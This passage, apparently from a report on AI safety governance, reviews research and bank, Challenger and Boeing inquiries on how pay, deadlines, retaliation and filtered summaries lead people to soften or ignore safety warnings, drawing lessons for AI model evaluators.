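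*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) examines almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications. Loan officers, whose pay depended on loan volume, entered each applicant's information. A formula then rated the applicant using only hard information, meaning recorded facts rather than the officer's opinion. Applicants who scored below a cutoff could not get the loan.

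When an application fell short of the cutoff, many officers re-entered it with different information, sometimes repeatedly, until it passed. In the working paper, Berg and colleagues used two tests to show that the cutoff caused this. They first compared applications just below the cutoff with those just above it. These applicants are very similar, so if officers re-enter the failed applications far more often, the likely reason is that they failed. They also found that when the cutoff changed, the repeated entries moved with it.

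Some repeats must have corrected honest mistakes. But loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default, which suggests that officers were often making the data look better rather than correcting it. The evidence that the cutoff caused the extra attempts is therefore strong, but the evidence that the pay scheme caused them is less direct, because every officer in the data was paid by volume, with no salaried officers for comparison.

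*Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes a controlled experiment in which a lender moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay by volume. The officers made 31 per cent more loans, the average loan grew by 15 per cent, and the default rate rose by 28 per cent. The increases in the number of loans and the default rate together imply about two-thirds more failed loans. The change in pay very probably caused this, but more defaults do not prove that anyone misreported anything. Some officers may have looked harder for customers and found riskier ones.

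Repeating a safety test can have the same effect as re-entering a loan application, even if nobody changes any data. Automated tests of AI models give slightly different scores each time. If a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of scoring below the limit on any one run, a team that may run the test up to five times and report the lowest score will pass the model 67 per cent of the time. Each run is a valid test, and the evaluator may sincerely believe that the first one went wrong.

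The team lead in the invented launch had sound reasons for asking for one repeat, but people seldom ask for a repeat when the first score is green. A company could set the number of runs before testing and show the board every score. In the lending data, the number of attempts predicted which loans would fail, so the number of test runs would probably be useful information too.

### When a deadline encourages a warning

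*Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008) describes an experiment on what makes people more willing to report that a software project is in trouble. The "mum effect" is people's reluctance to pass on bad news. The experiment found that launch deadlines can encourage this kind of reporting, though discussions of AI safety usually treat them as a reason to keep quiet.

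Park and colleagues concluded that managers may be able to make people more willing to report by stressing that little time remains to correct defects before delivery, after which the defects will start to do damage. Employees may also be more willing to tell their managers about a problem when an outside supplier is at fault, as long as the supplier cannot hide the problem completely.

The chance to shift blame seems to influence willingness to report more reliably than urgency does. In an earlier conference paper, also called *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (2006), the chance to shift blame affected willingness both directly and indirectly, while urgency had only an indirect effect. An indirect effect works by first changing another judgement, such as how serious the problem seems, so mentioning the deadline will not help if that judgement stays the same.

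This makes the evidence on deadlines less contradictory than it looks. "We launch in nine days" can mean that a warning would be very inconvenient, or that nine days are left to prevent harm. Managers have some control over which meaning their staff hear. The second meaning is less persuasive when the company can still correct the model after release by adding a filter on its own servers. It is more persuasive when the company plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because it cannot take back downloaded copies.

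The finding about blame is only partly encouraging for safety evaluators. The faults they find are usually someone else's, but that person is a colleague who may share their manager and launch bonus, so the comparison with an outside supplier is weak.

Experiments of this kind are good at establishing causes because the researchers control what each participant is told about the project. But participants only say whether they would report a problem, which is easier than reporting one. A participant who says she would speak up doesn't risk losing a bonus or have to face the product team the next morning. The results are therefore a better guide to how a message about deadlines changes people's reactions than to how many real employees would come forward.

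### Risk officers with rank and pay

An evaluator's report may also have more effect if the person who receives it has power in the company. Banks offer a way to examine this because many have a chief risk officer, who runs the risk control function, and these officers differ a good deal in how much power they have.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at the 74 largest listed bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) in the United States. The index includes the chief risk officer's rank and pay, on the reasoning that a bank that listens to its risk officer will usually treat that person as an important executive.

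The final version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in 2013, covers 1995 to 2010. Banks with a higher score in one year had lower tail risk afterwards, meaning less exposure to rare but very large losses, and also earned a higher return on assets. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares performed better. The result on returns helps make the case for strong risk control inside a company, because executives often assume that it costs money.

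The index was measured before the losses, which supports a causal reading but does not rule out selection. A board that dislikes risk may appoint a powerful risk officer and also tell its traders to be careful, and the losses might then have been just as low with a junior officer in the post. The index also measures the risk officer's standing rather than how much staff report. The higher-scoring banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's study may have done better because staff reported more problems, because executives took the same reports more seriously, or because the risk officer stopped dangerous business before anyone had to report it.

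A company that appoints a chief risk officer because the law requires it may benefit less from the post. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required large American banks to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, which uses this requirement as a natural experiment, points out that a bank might comply and still treat both as "nothing more than a nuisance". An AI company could treat a safety officer the same way. An outsider would learn little from the officer's title and more from his pay, his access to the board and the number of launches he had delayed.

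### What reporting has cost people

The best-known figure on retaliation comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009). They collected 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and read about 800 news articles on each to identify who first brought it to light. Employees did so in 17 per cent of cases, auditors in 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial-markets regulator, in 7 per cent.

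In 82 per cent of cases where the employee's name was public, the employee alleged retaliation in the form of dismissal, resignation under pressure or a significant change in duties. Many said they would not report again.

The 82 per cent figure comes from employees' own allegations in at most about twenty cases. It also leaves out many of the employees who took the most care to protect themselves, because in 45 per cent of the cases that employees exposed, the employee stayed anonymous to avoid penalties. The figure therefore does not measure the chance that a whistleblower will suffer, although people often quote it that way.

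Dyck and colleagues note that they also could not observe frauds that somebody caught before the public heard of them. An ordinary internal report is most likely to have worked in those cases, perhaps without harm to the person who made it, so leaving them out makes reporting look more dangerous than it is. The sample also omits employees who knew about a fraud but said nothing because they expected to lose their jobs, which may make reporting look safer than it is.

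In a larger study, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos followed up to 1,168 people who had sued their employers under the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government. They traced their careers through court records, a professional networking site and background checks. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower than those of similar colleagues, and ordinary employees, rather than managers, bore most of the loss.

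This is serious but far from ruinous. The two findings are compatible, because a person can lose a job, find another and end up earning 8 per cent less. Comparing people who sue their employer with similar colleagues reduces selection bias, but the two groups may still differ in ways that records don't show. For example, those who sue may already have been on bad terms with their managers.

For an evaluator earning $300,000 a year, an 8 per cent loss would be $24,000 a year, so the $60,000 career cost in the invented example would equal two and a half years of that loss. Suing an employer is far more hostile than reporting a red status, so the usual penalty for a red is probably smaller. But the person who reports a red stays at the company, and the penalties she faces there might not reduce her income until years later.

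Professionals who check other people's work also face incentives against reporting problems. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors who exposed a client's fraud were more likely to lose that client than auditors who did not. They found no significant evidence that these auditors gained other clients in return, so any reputation for integrity they earned did not bring in enough business to detect.

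All of these people had gone public or to the authorities, which is unusual. Weil, Costa and Schneider surveyed American workers in shops and restaurants and found that 38 per cent had experienced a violation of labour law. Of those, 26.5 per cent complained, mainly to management, and only 1.4 per cent reported to a government agency. Studies of whistleblowers describe the small group who report outside their employer, so they are a poor guide to what happens to the much larger number who tell a manager, which is what a safety evaluator does when she reports red.

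### When losing a job costs less

If fear of dismissal keeps people quiet, they should speak up more when dismissal is less damaging. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in unemployment benefits. Higher benefits give a worker more to live on if she loses her job, but they don't change her employer's safety record or her own honesty.

They found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator after benefits rose. Regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties, a sign that many of the additional complaints were justified. The increase was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations or weak internal controls. A changing economy would not easily explain that pattern. This is good evidence that higher benefits led to more complaints, although states do not set benefits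 at random and some other change could have contributed.

After the recession of 2007 to 2009, North Carolina cut its unemployment insurance by half. Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, found that charges of sexual harassment then became more than 30 per cent more selective, meaning that people came forward only with stronger cases.

This suggests that borderline warnings disappear first. An evaluator who finds a score of 95 against a limit of 60 might report it whatever the consequences, but might not report a 68 if they had some doubt about the test questions and a mortgage to pay. Takáts's argument about excessive reporting implies that some of this silence is useful, since weak complaints take up a regulator's time. But the extra complaints that Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied led to more penalties, so fear had been suppressing many complaints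 that deserved attention, at least in workplace safety.

Unemployment benefits would replace only a small part of a well-paid AI researcher's income, so they would do little for her. The result supports measures that reduce her loss by a comparable proportion, such as guaranteed pay for a period after dismissal.

Laws can instead make dismissal harder. Employers in most of the United States can normally dismiss a worker without giving a reason. From the 1970s onwards, many states adopted an exception that forbids them from firing someone for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) found that the exception substantially reduced workplace injuries, and attributed 14 per cent of the decline in the fatal injury rate between 1979 and 1994 to it.

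In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) reported that protections written into statutes improved safety only when employers faced sufficiently strong penalties for breaking them. This may help explain why Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the new whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 affected how often employees exposed fraud. However, their data ended in 2004, so the law had little time to work.

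Employees also stay silent for reasons other than fear. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, point out that employees often do not know that a regulator accepts tips, or doubt that it will investigate them. An evaluator who expects no retaliation may still stay quiet if her last three red reports changed nothing, and a longer notice period or a ban on firing would not help with that.

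### Where experiments and company data agree and clash

The evidence is most consistent about pay. In Gujarat and in the loan data, people with money at stake produced results on the passing side of a limit, even though these were measurements and recorded facts. Factory auditing and retail lending have little else in common, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one trade. Safety evaluators work with evidence that is more open to interpretation, so an evaluator who wants a pass has more ways to justify one.

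Rewards for telling the truth also seem to work, although some economists recommend flat pay for testers. Reported pollution in Gujarat rose when pay for accuracy began. In the American fraud cases, employees exposed 41 per cent of healthcare frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, and someone who exposes fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for several other possible differences between healthcare and other industries.

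Both rewards came only after someone had confirmed the truth. The auditor's report had to match a recheck, and the whistleblower was paid only after the government recovered its money. Prendergast's case against incentive pay, by contrast, concerns a boss who never finds out who was right. An AI company could therefore reasonably pay evaluators for scores that a second team reproduces. Paying them for each red judgement would be a mistake, because nobody can confirm most such judgements and the company would soon have more red reports than it could use.

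Banks with strong, independent risk functions suffered smaller losses, but formal independence was not enough to make the Gujarat auditors report honestly. They worked for separate firms and had certificates to lose, which gave them more formal independence than almost any bank risk officer has, yet they wrongly passed 29 of every 100 readings. The factory could replace them, whereas a chief risk officer on an executive's salary is much harder to replace quietly. The bank index may have measured that job security. The Gujarat experiment is the stronger evidence because selection cannot explain its result, and it suggests that control over an evaluator's pay and next assignment matters more than her place on the organisation chart.

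None of these studies followed a warning up through several managers. The auditors in Gujarat sent their readings to the regulator as well as to the factory, the loan officers entered their assessments into a computer, and the safety complaints went straight to a government agency, so nobody in between could soften them. If a factory manager had written the summary that the regulator read, the auditors might have become just as honest after the reform while the regulator learned much less.

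## Bank inquiries: how warnings were softened and who paid for raising them

Investigators of three large banks, who published their findings between 2017 and 2021, traced what happened to warnings after people first raised them. Banks have no launch day for a model, so deadlines matter less in these cases than the other three pressures. The closest equivalent is a sale or a client that brings in money now, while any harm comes later.

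### Three Red reports at the Commonwealth Bank

In August 2017 AUSTRAC, Australia's anti-money-laundering agency, began legal action against the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest financial institution. Later that month the banking regulator, APRA, announced an independent inquiry into how the bank was run. The inquiry's report, *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018), drew on over 90 interviews, more than 10,000 documents and about 6,000 replies to a staff survey.

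The bank's internal auditors rated their reports on the most serious weaknesses "Red", and they issued three Red reports on the bank's money-laundering controls. The first came in 2013. In the second, in 2015, they noted that no progress had been made on an issue from 2013 because nobody was responsible for the process. By the third, in September 2016, significant issues from both earlier reports were still open, and some that managers had marked as fixed were open again. The auditors told the chair of the board's audit committee, without softening the message, that the bank had been slow to act.

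Most of the committee probably never read those words. The bank did not routinely give members the Red reports, and members other than the chair hardly ever asked for them. They relied on the internal auditors' summary, which the chair and the auditor talked them through. The managers responsible for a weakness did not normally have to appear before the committee, and it received no figures on how many serious issues were overdue or had come up before. The committee described its approach as a "light hand on the tiller". Directors and senior managers told the panel that the bank's governance was very effective, and some called the audit committee "world class".

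Without the full reports or a count of repeated findings, a director could easily miss that the third warning repeated the first. A warning can therefore seem less serious to a board even when nobody has tried to soften it. The panel did not accuse the auditors of writing misleading summaries, and the auditors had no obvious reason to play down their own findings.

The audit committee discussed the second Red report in August 2015 but did not formally refer it to the risk committee, which was supposed to judge how much danger the bank was in. The risk committee's papers did not reflect the seriousness of the problem until November 2016, when the risk department rated money laundering as the bank's top operational risk. Directors who sat only on the risk committee could not recall receiving the Red reports. The chair of each committee also sat on the other, and the bank had relied on this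 overlap to share information between them.

Laker and colleagues also found three cases in which managers had stressed the good news:

- An update to the audit committee summarised an outside review of the bank's controls but passed on essentially only the positive findings.
- A message to the risk committee mentioned gaps in the controls but reassured directors that compliance was largely working, and gave a single example of a control that had worked.
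- Managers filtered messages to the board of a subsidiary so that they could keep their freedom in handling a problem, according to people the panel interviewed.

The second message is very like the team lead's summary in the invented launch.

The panel did not identify a systemic issue in what managers told the board and its committees. The evidence doesn't support treating the money-laundering case as a story of executives hiding bad news. Investigators can only spot softening when they have an earlier version to compare, so there may have been more than three cases, but nothing in the inquiry shows that there were many more.

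### Warnings that everyone accepted and nobody fixed

Staff at the Commonwealth Bank raised problems readily. The bank began a campaign called SpeakUP in 2014, and in 2016 the number of issues that staff and auditors identified rose by 24 per cent. People in the panel's focus groups said they felt safe raising issues. The panel reviewed some whistleblower cases and found that the bank had handled them properly.

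The time taken to resolve serious audit issues rose from 200 to 275 days over the three years to June 2017. The panel found that by October 2017, more than a quarter of the open, high-rated issues from audits that had given a unit a poor rating had had their deadlines extended at least twice. Managers closed other issues too early. Internal auditors found that 12 per cent of the closures they reviewed for the first half of 2016 had left some of the risk in place.

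More reporting may have slowed the fixes. The auditors noted that the number of serious issues had risen 44 per cent over 11 months and that the volume was putting pressure on staff. This resembles Takáts's problem of too many reports, except that the bank's reports seem to have been mostly accurate. Many described symptoms of the same few underlying faults, and the bank lacked the people to deal with them.

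By closing an issue too early, a manager can turn a red into a green without arguing with the person who raised it, and may believe that the fix is good enough. In April 2015 the bank's auditors found that about 64,000 customers had been unemployed when the bank sold them insurance with a credit card. The insurance was supposed to help people who lost their jobs or fell ill, but these customers could not claim those benefits unless they found work. Managers added a question about employment to branch and telephone sales, but only some fine print to online sales. In February 2016 the audit committee heard that the issue was closed. Eighteen months later ASIC, the regulator for financial conduct, announced that the bank would refund more than A$10 million to 65,000 customers.

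The bank's budget rules made early fixes harder. The bank gave priority to risk-reduction projects only if they dealt with problems of high probability and high impact, so it set aside no money for problems with a medium rating. Finance staff who reviewed the proposals asked questions such as "Any fines levied historically?" One person told the panel that funding would not have come without the "ammunition" of APRA's letters.

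An AI company would create the same difficulty if it paid for better safeguards only after a model had crossed a limit. An amber status would bring no help, so an evaluator who wanted a filter repaired would have a reason to report red. Unlike the other four pressures, this one encourages red reports, and it would also make a red status less informative.

The Commonwealth Bank's record is also relevant to the invented launch, where the company released the model and promised a study by biologists afterwards. Once the model is out, that study has to compete with the next product for staff and attention. If managers can extend the study's deadline without asking the board, the promise is a weak reason for changing a red status to an approval.

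### Who lost their bonuses at the Commonwealth Bank

From 2015 the bank's rules tied bonuses to how employees handled risk. Managers judged whether each employee had fully met, partially met or not met the bank's risk requirements. An employee rated "not met" lost the year's bonus. If the rating was "partially met", the manager could reduce the bonus but did not have to.

| Staff rated below "fully met" | 2015-16 | 2016-17 |
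|---|---|---|
| Rated "partially met", bonus not reduced | 457 | 382 |
| Bonus reduced | 281 | 1,027 |

In the first of these years, 62 per cent of the people who had only partially met the requirements kept their full bonus. They included every such person at general manager level or above, even though the auditors and APRA were reporting weak controls at the time. Of the 281 reductions, 207 were 10 per cent or less. The bank applied the rule more widely in the second year, which the panel thought might have been a response to press scrutiny of executives' pay.

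In early August 2017, a board committee proposed cutting the bonuses of the chief executive and his team by 10 per cent for risk problems that had been open too long. It proposed further cuts of 10 to 25 per cent for specific failures, including those in the money-laundering controls. The chief executive would still have received a bonus worth about 85 per cent of his fixed pay. Then AUSTRAC announced its lawsuit, and the board reduced all of these bonuses to zero. Laker and colleagues judged that the committee had already had enough information to make a larger cut. An executive could reasonably have concluded that publicity would reduce a bonus more than a Red report would.

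Some managers openly resisted penalising people for a warning. "I find it difficult to 'punish' people for a red audit", one senior leader objected in August 2016, pointing out that no incident had occurred. The same leader did want to hold one senior member of the risk and compliance staff responsible, although under the bank's own rules the business owned its risks. The complaint was that this person had failed to put something in place, not that they had raised an alarm.

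The panel documented a few instances of softened warnings, and found that senior people seldom faced serious consequences for poor risk management. The pay rules plausibly caused the slow fixes, but this is an inference. Financial results made up a quarter of even the chief risk officer's short-term bonus measures, and the bank raised this share to 30 per cent for 2017-18.

There is less evidence that blocking something harmed people's careers. In the staff survey, 95 per cent of executive general managers were confident that the bank would protect them if they reported misconduct or other risk issues through a confidential channel, but only 68 per cent of middle managers were. The survey measured what people expected, and the middle managers who doubted they would be protected may have been wrong. The inquiry shows that managers postponed the dates for fixes, but it offers little evidence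 that deadlines stopped anyone from speaking up.

Shareholders also bore a cost, because APRA (2018) raised the bank's minimum capital requirement by A$1 billion until the bank had carried out the panel's recommendations.

### Wells Fargo's sales goals

Branch staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and some moved customers' money between accounts to make the new ones look used. The bank's independent directors investigated with the help of the law firm Shearman & Sterling, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) blamed a distorted sales culture in the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches.

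The division's leaders set sales goals they expected only half of the regions to meet. Daily and monthly reports ranked managers by sales, and some managers called their staff several times a day to check progress. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a $250 bonus for the quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800.

Employees who broke the rules most often blamed pressure to sell. They mentioned the bonus less often, perhaps because it was fairly small, whereas missing sales goals could bring public criticism or dismissal.

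The division raised its daily targets every January. One measure of quality was the share of new accounts into which customers paid more than a trivial sum, since people seldom put money into an account they don't want. Every year from 2008 onwards, this share was lower in January than in an average month. Other seasonal habits may have contributed, but the pattern suggests that a target tied to a date can lower the quality of work even when the staff and branches stay the same.

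The bank had early warnings. In 2004 an internal investigator reported that cases of staff manipulating sales figures had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680. That same year Carrie Tolstedt wrote to John Stumpf, who was chief executive when the scandal broke, that paying bankers for daily sales alone would be "asking for trouble". Tolstedt later ran the Community Bank and defended its sales goals despite knowing the risk.

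### What happened to people who objected

Several of Tolstedt's regional leaders told her that the goals were too high and led to accounts that customers did not need. Lisa Stevens, who ran the branches in California and later the whole West Coast, argued for changing the goals and took her concerns to the bank's chief risk officer. These objections had some effect. The division slowed the growth of its goals in 2013 and dropped the ranking reports in 2014 after regional leaders recommended doing so.

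But Tolstedt disliked being challenged, and the directors found that even senior people in her division were often afraid to disagree with her or discouraged from doing so. Their executive summary describes this fear in general terms and gives no example of someone who lost a job or a promotion for objecting, so readers have to infer the penalty. It is much more specific about the risks of missing a sales goal. When the board dismissed four of the division's officers in February 2017, it gave credit to leaders who had made good-faith efforts to raise concerns, but most of them had spoken up years earlier.

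The chief risk officer could do little to help the objectors. Risk managers in each business answered mainly to the head of that business, so he depended on the Community Bank's own risk officer for information about it. He could try to persuade Tolstedt but had little power to overrule her. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* and the IIA's papers give reason to expect this weakness when the people who check a business also work for it.

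### How 230 dismissals became 5,300

The bank dismissed employees whom it caught breaking the sales rules. The number of dismissals was therefore a rough measure of how widespread the problem was, and the board's Risk Committee expressly asked for the total. Directors received these answers:

| Date | What directors learned |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | 230 employees dismissed, with no total for the division |
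| October 2015 | A presentation by Tolstedt that many directors thought played down the problem |
| May 2016 | 1,327 dismissals in 2014 and 960 in 2015 |
| July 2016 | 483 dismissals in the first five months of 2016 |
| September 2016 | About 5,300 dismissals between January 2011 and March 2016 |

The board learned the last figure through the bank's settlements with the authorities. It covers more than five years, so comparing it directly with the 230 exaggerates the gap. Still, the division dismissed 1,327 people in 2014 alone, nearly six times the number the committee heard the following May.

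The directors concluded that Tolstedt and her risk officer had worked to keep the numbers from the board. They thought the two probably wanted to deal with the problem on their own terms and did not mean to encourage misconduct. This is a guess about motive, since Tolstedt, on her lawyers' advice, declined to be interviewed. If it is right, a manager who is sincerely trying to solve a problem may still soften a warning about it to keep a worried board from interfering.

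Stumpf saw a more complete figure in November 2013, when he learned that the bank had dismissed about 1 per cent of the division's employees for breaking sales rules. He and Tolstedt welcomed this as proof that nearly everyone behaved well. The directors later pointed out that the figure counted only people the bank had caught, and that a further 1 per cent each year adds up. Readers can evidently soften a number themselves by choosing a flattering comparison. Similarly, a safeguard that blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests to an AI model sounds reassuring, but it lets through 10,000 in every million.

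Of the three banks, Wells Fargo provides the firmest evidence of softening, because the records show both what the committee asked for and what it received. The effect of pay and the January targets on sales is also well documented, but their effect on what managers told the board is only inferred. According to one witness, Tolstedt feared that ending the January campaign would damage sales for the whole year. That fear gives her a motive for resisting criticism but does not prove that it shaped her reports.

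Branch employees faced consequences first, losing their jobs. After the settlements, the board took back or withheld more than $180 million from senior leaders, including about $69 million from Stumpf and $66 million from Tolstedt. The heads of risk, law, human resources and audit also lost their 2016 bonuses.

Critics doubted that the board could judge itself. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the investigation largely ignored the directors' own central role, and HR Reporter made the same complaint in the title *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself*. The concern was fair because, according to a California State Assembly document, the four directors in charge of the investigation included the board's chair and the chair of its Risk Committee, whose members believed that management had misinformed them. The directors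 did admit some faults, such as failing to insist on detailed plans. The dated figures in their report are more reliable than its assessment of the board's blame.

### Credit Suisse and the limits that Archegos broke

Archegos Capital Management was a private firm that invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It was a client of the prime services unit at Credit Suisse, and the Swiss bank lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos defaulted in March 2021. A special committee of four directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. Credit Suisse (2021) published the results, which drew on more than 80 interviews over three months.

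A bank limits how much risk it will accept from one client. When a client's trades exceed that limit, the bank has a red status that needs no interpretation. Archegos, a client of Credit Suisse, persistently exceeded its limits. According to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos*, the investigators found that the bank's systems had identified the risks but that prime services had "systematically ignored" them. In the days before Archegos collapsed, the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral, the assets it held as security against a default.

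So this was mainly a failure to act on a warning. The investigators blamed the failure to control limit breaches on poor supervision in both the investment bank and the risk department that was supposed to check it, according to a summary quoted in *What does Credit Suisse investigation into Archegos fiasco reveal?* (Moharkan, 2021). Once a client has been over its limit for months without harm, staff may well start to regard the breach as normal.

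Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse's Archegos disaster* describes a business that was more afraid of losing a client than of the risks the client brought, and a risk department that was not tough enough. The reason for the department's weakness is less clear. Risk staff might have lacked the rank to insist, as Ellul and Yerramilli's research on powerful risk officers would suggest, or they might have had it and not used it. The business unit also had two heads, each of whom believed that the other ran the relevant business, so a risk officer who wanted to object would have had trouble finding the right person to object to.

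News of the breaches did not reach the people who could have ended them. *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss* (Hetzner, 2021) reported that senior managers did not know how exposed the bank was until Archegos collapsed. The bank had a capital and risk committee whose job included passing on important risk information. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* suggests that the finance chief, who sat on that committee, might have raised the breaches there if he had reviewed certain quarterly reports. This is conjecture, because nobody outside the bank knew who was responsible for those reports.

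The investigators documented a commercial motive. They wrote that the business was "focused on maximizing short-term profits", as quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Credit Suisse's Archegos post mortem slams management* (2021), but they found no evidence of fraud or illegal activity. It is plausible that individual bonuses led people to ignore the limits, or that risk staff kept quiet to protect their careers, but both are inferences that go beyond these findings. The failure to tell senior managers does not prove that anyone softened a report. The findings include no launch-style deadline.

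After Archegos collapsed, Credit Suisse penalised 23 people, including nine executives it removed, and recovered about $70 million in pay, a little over 1 per cent of what it had lost.

### Hindsight and the missing banks

The people who investigated the three banks already knew what had gone wrong, so they knew which warnings to look for. In early 2018 the Commonwealth Bank's register held about 3,000 open or past issues, 9,000 incidents and 6,000 risks, and the money-laundering reports stand out among them partly because AUSTRAC later sued. Hindsight is less of a concern with the Red reports, because the auditors gave them the highest rating at the time and repeated them. It is more of a concern with the three "good news" messages, which may have looked like ordinary summaries when managers wrote them.

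A greater difficulty is that all three inquiries began with a failure. Suppose that 90 out of 100 banks give their audit committees only summaries, and that ten banks suffer a scandal by chance. About nine of those ten would have relied on summaries. Investigators would keep finding this habit and be tempted to blame it, although it had made no difference. Finding out whether full reports protect a bank would require comparing banks that use them with banks that don't.

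Laker and colleagues compared the Commonwealth Bank with good practice elsewhere, using experts from the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, and concluded that its audit committee saw far less detail than was usual. The comparison makes the finding more persuasive, but it doesn't show how many banks follow good practice or whether doing so prevented any scandals. A separate APRA review of large financial institutions found that they rarely reduced individual executives' bonuses, so leniency over bonuses, the simplest explanation, cannot alone explain why this bank got into trouble and others did not.

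APRA also asked the largest institutions to assess themselves against the panel's findings and to have their boards endorse the results. These self-assessments would provide some of the missing comparisons, though the boards would be judging their own work. The Commonwealth Bank's board had repeatedly judged its audit committee to be working well in the years when the Red reports were accumulating.

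The choice of investigators also affects what an inquiry looks for. Directors commissioned the investigations at Wells Fargo and Credit Suisse. The Commonwealth Bank panel was more independent of the bank, but Laker had chaired APRA, the bank's regulator, until 2014, which included part of the five years to 2018 that the inquiry concentrated on. The bank's own audit reports, minutes and pay records support most of the panel's findings, which limits how much his earlier role could have affected them.

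Inquiries seldom examine warnings that worked. AI companies could fill this gap by recording what happened after every red report, including those that delayed a launch or turned out to be wrong.

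## Aviation and spaceflight inquiries: deadline pressure on engineers who sign off safety

Investigators of the space shuttle Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner looked at engineers who had to judge safety as a deadline approached and their employer waited for the answer. The inquiries into the three banks offer little evidence about deadlines because the banks had no launch dates.

### The night before Challenger's launch

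Challenger broke apart soon after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. Morton Thiokol made the boosters under contract, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center oversaw its work.

The evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers, who knew the O-rings best, warned Marshall that the cold weather forecast for the morning could make them fail. During a telephone conference with NASA, Thiokol recommended in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C), which was a red status with a numerical limit.

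NASA's managers had reasonable grounds for challenging the data. Gas had also got past the O-rings on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to weaken the link with cold. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Thiokol then asked for a short break, during which its senior managers reversed the recommendation without their engineers' agreement. One manager was told to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management one". Bob Lund, the vice-president for engineering, had supported the engineers until then. The Online Ethics Center attributes his change of mind to pressure from both NASA and Thiokol's management.

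The statistician Edward Tufte has argued that the engineers might have won the argument if they had presented the record of every O-ring. He may be right, but they needed to win it only because the people on the call did not treat doubt as a reason to wait. Under a rule like OpenAI's, which counts doubt towards red, mixed data would have been enough for a red status.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually known as the Rogers Commission, found that the senior NASA officials who decided to launch did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, or that its engineers still objected after their managers reversed that recommendation. The officials also did not clearly understand a warning from Rockwell, another contractor, that ice on the launch pad made it unsafe to launch. The Commission thought it highly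 unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts, but it made that judgement in hindsight and nobody can test it.

Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, learned at the launch that Stanley Reinartz of Marshall had not passed on the engineers' concerns to other NASA officials. McDonald later told the Commission about the conference.

If Reinartz had mentioned the argument, senior officials could have asked why a contractor's advice had changed within hours. A rule requiring the first rating to accompany the revised one would have had the same effect. Under such a rule, the chief executive in the hypothetical AI launch would have seen that the amber rating had originally been red.

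*Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, records that the Commission blamed the accident mainly on poor communication and management at the centre, and says this interpretation has dominated discussion ever since. Historians may still argue about the managers' motives, but the sequence of events is clearer than in most cases of softened warnings, because investigators could compare a written recommendation with what the decision-makers heard.

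### How a manufacturer's employee signs for the regulator

Thiokol's engineers could only advise, but in American civil aviation, some of a manufacturer's own engineers are authorized to approve its work on the government's behalf.

An airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and to get one the manufacturer must show that the design meets each regulation. Congress has allowed the regulator to delegate part of the checking since the 1920s. Under a rule from 2005, the FAA can authorise a whole company to do it, and it authorised Boeing in 2009. The work then goes in roughly this order:

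1. Boeing's design engineers, acting for the company as applicant, write a document that shows how a part meets a regulation.
2. The FAA's Boeing office reviews the document itself or leaves it to Boeing's delegates. It can do the second without having read the document.
3. A delegate, who is also a Boeing employee, studies the evidence or watches the test, and makes a finding for the FAA that the part does or does not comply.
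4. The FAA relies on these findings, together with its own, when it issues the certificate.

Delegates routinely do more than 90 per cent of the checking on large airliner projects, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*. Boeing has more than 1,000 delegates.

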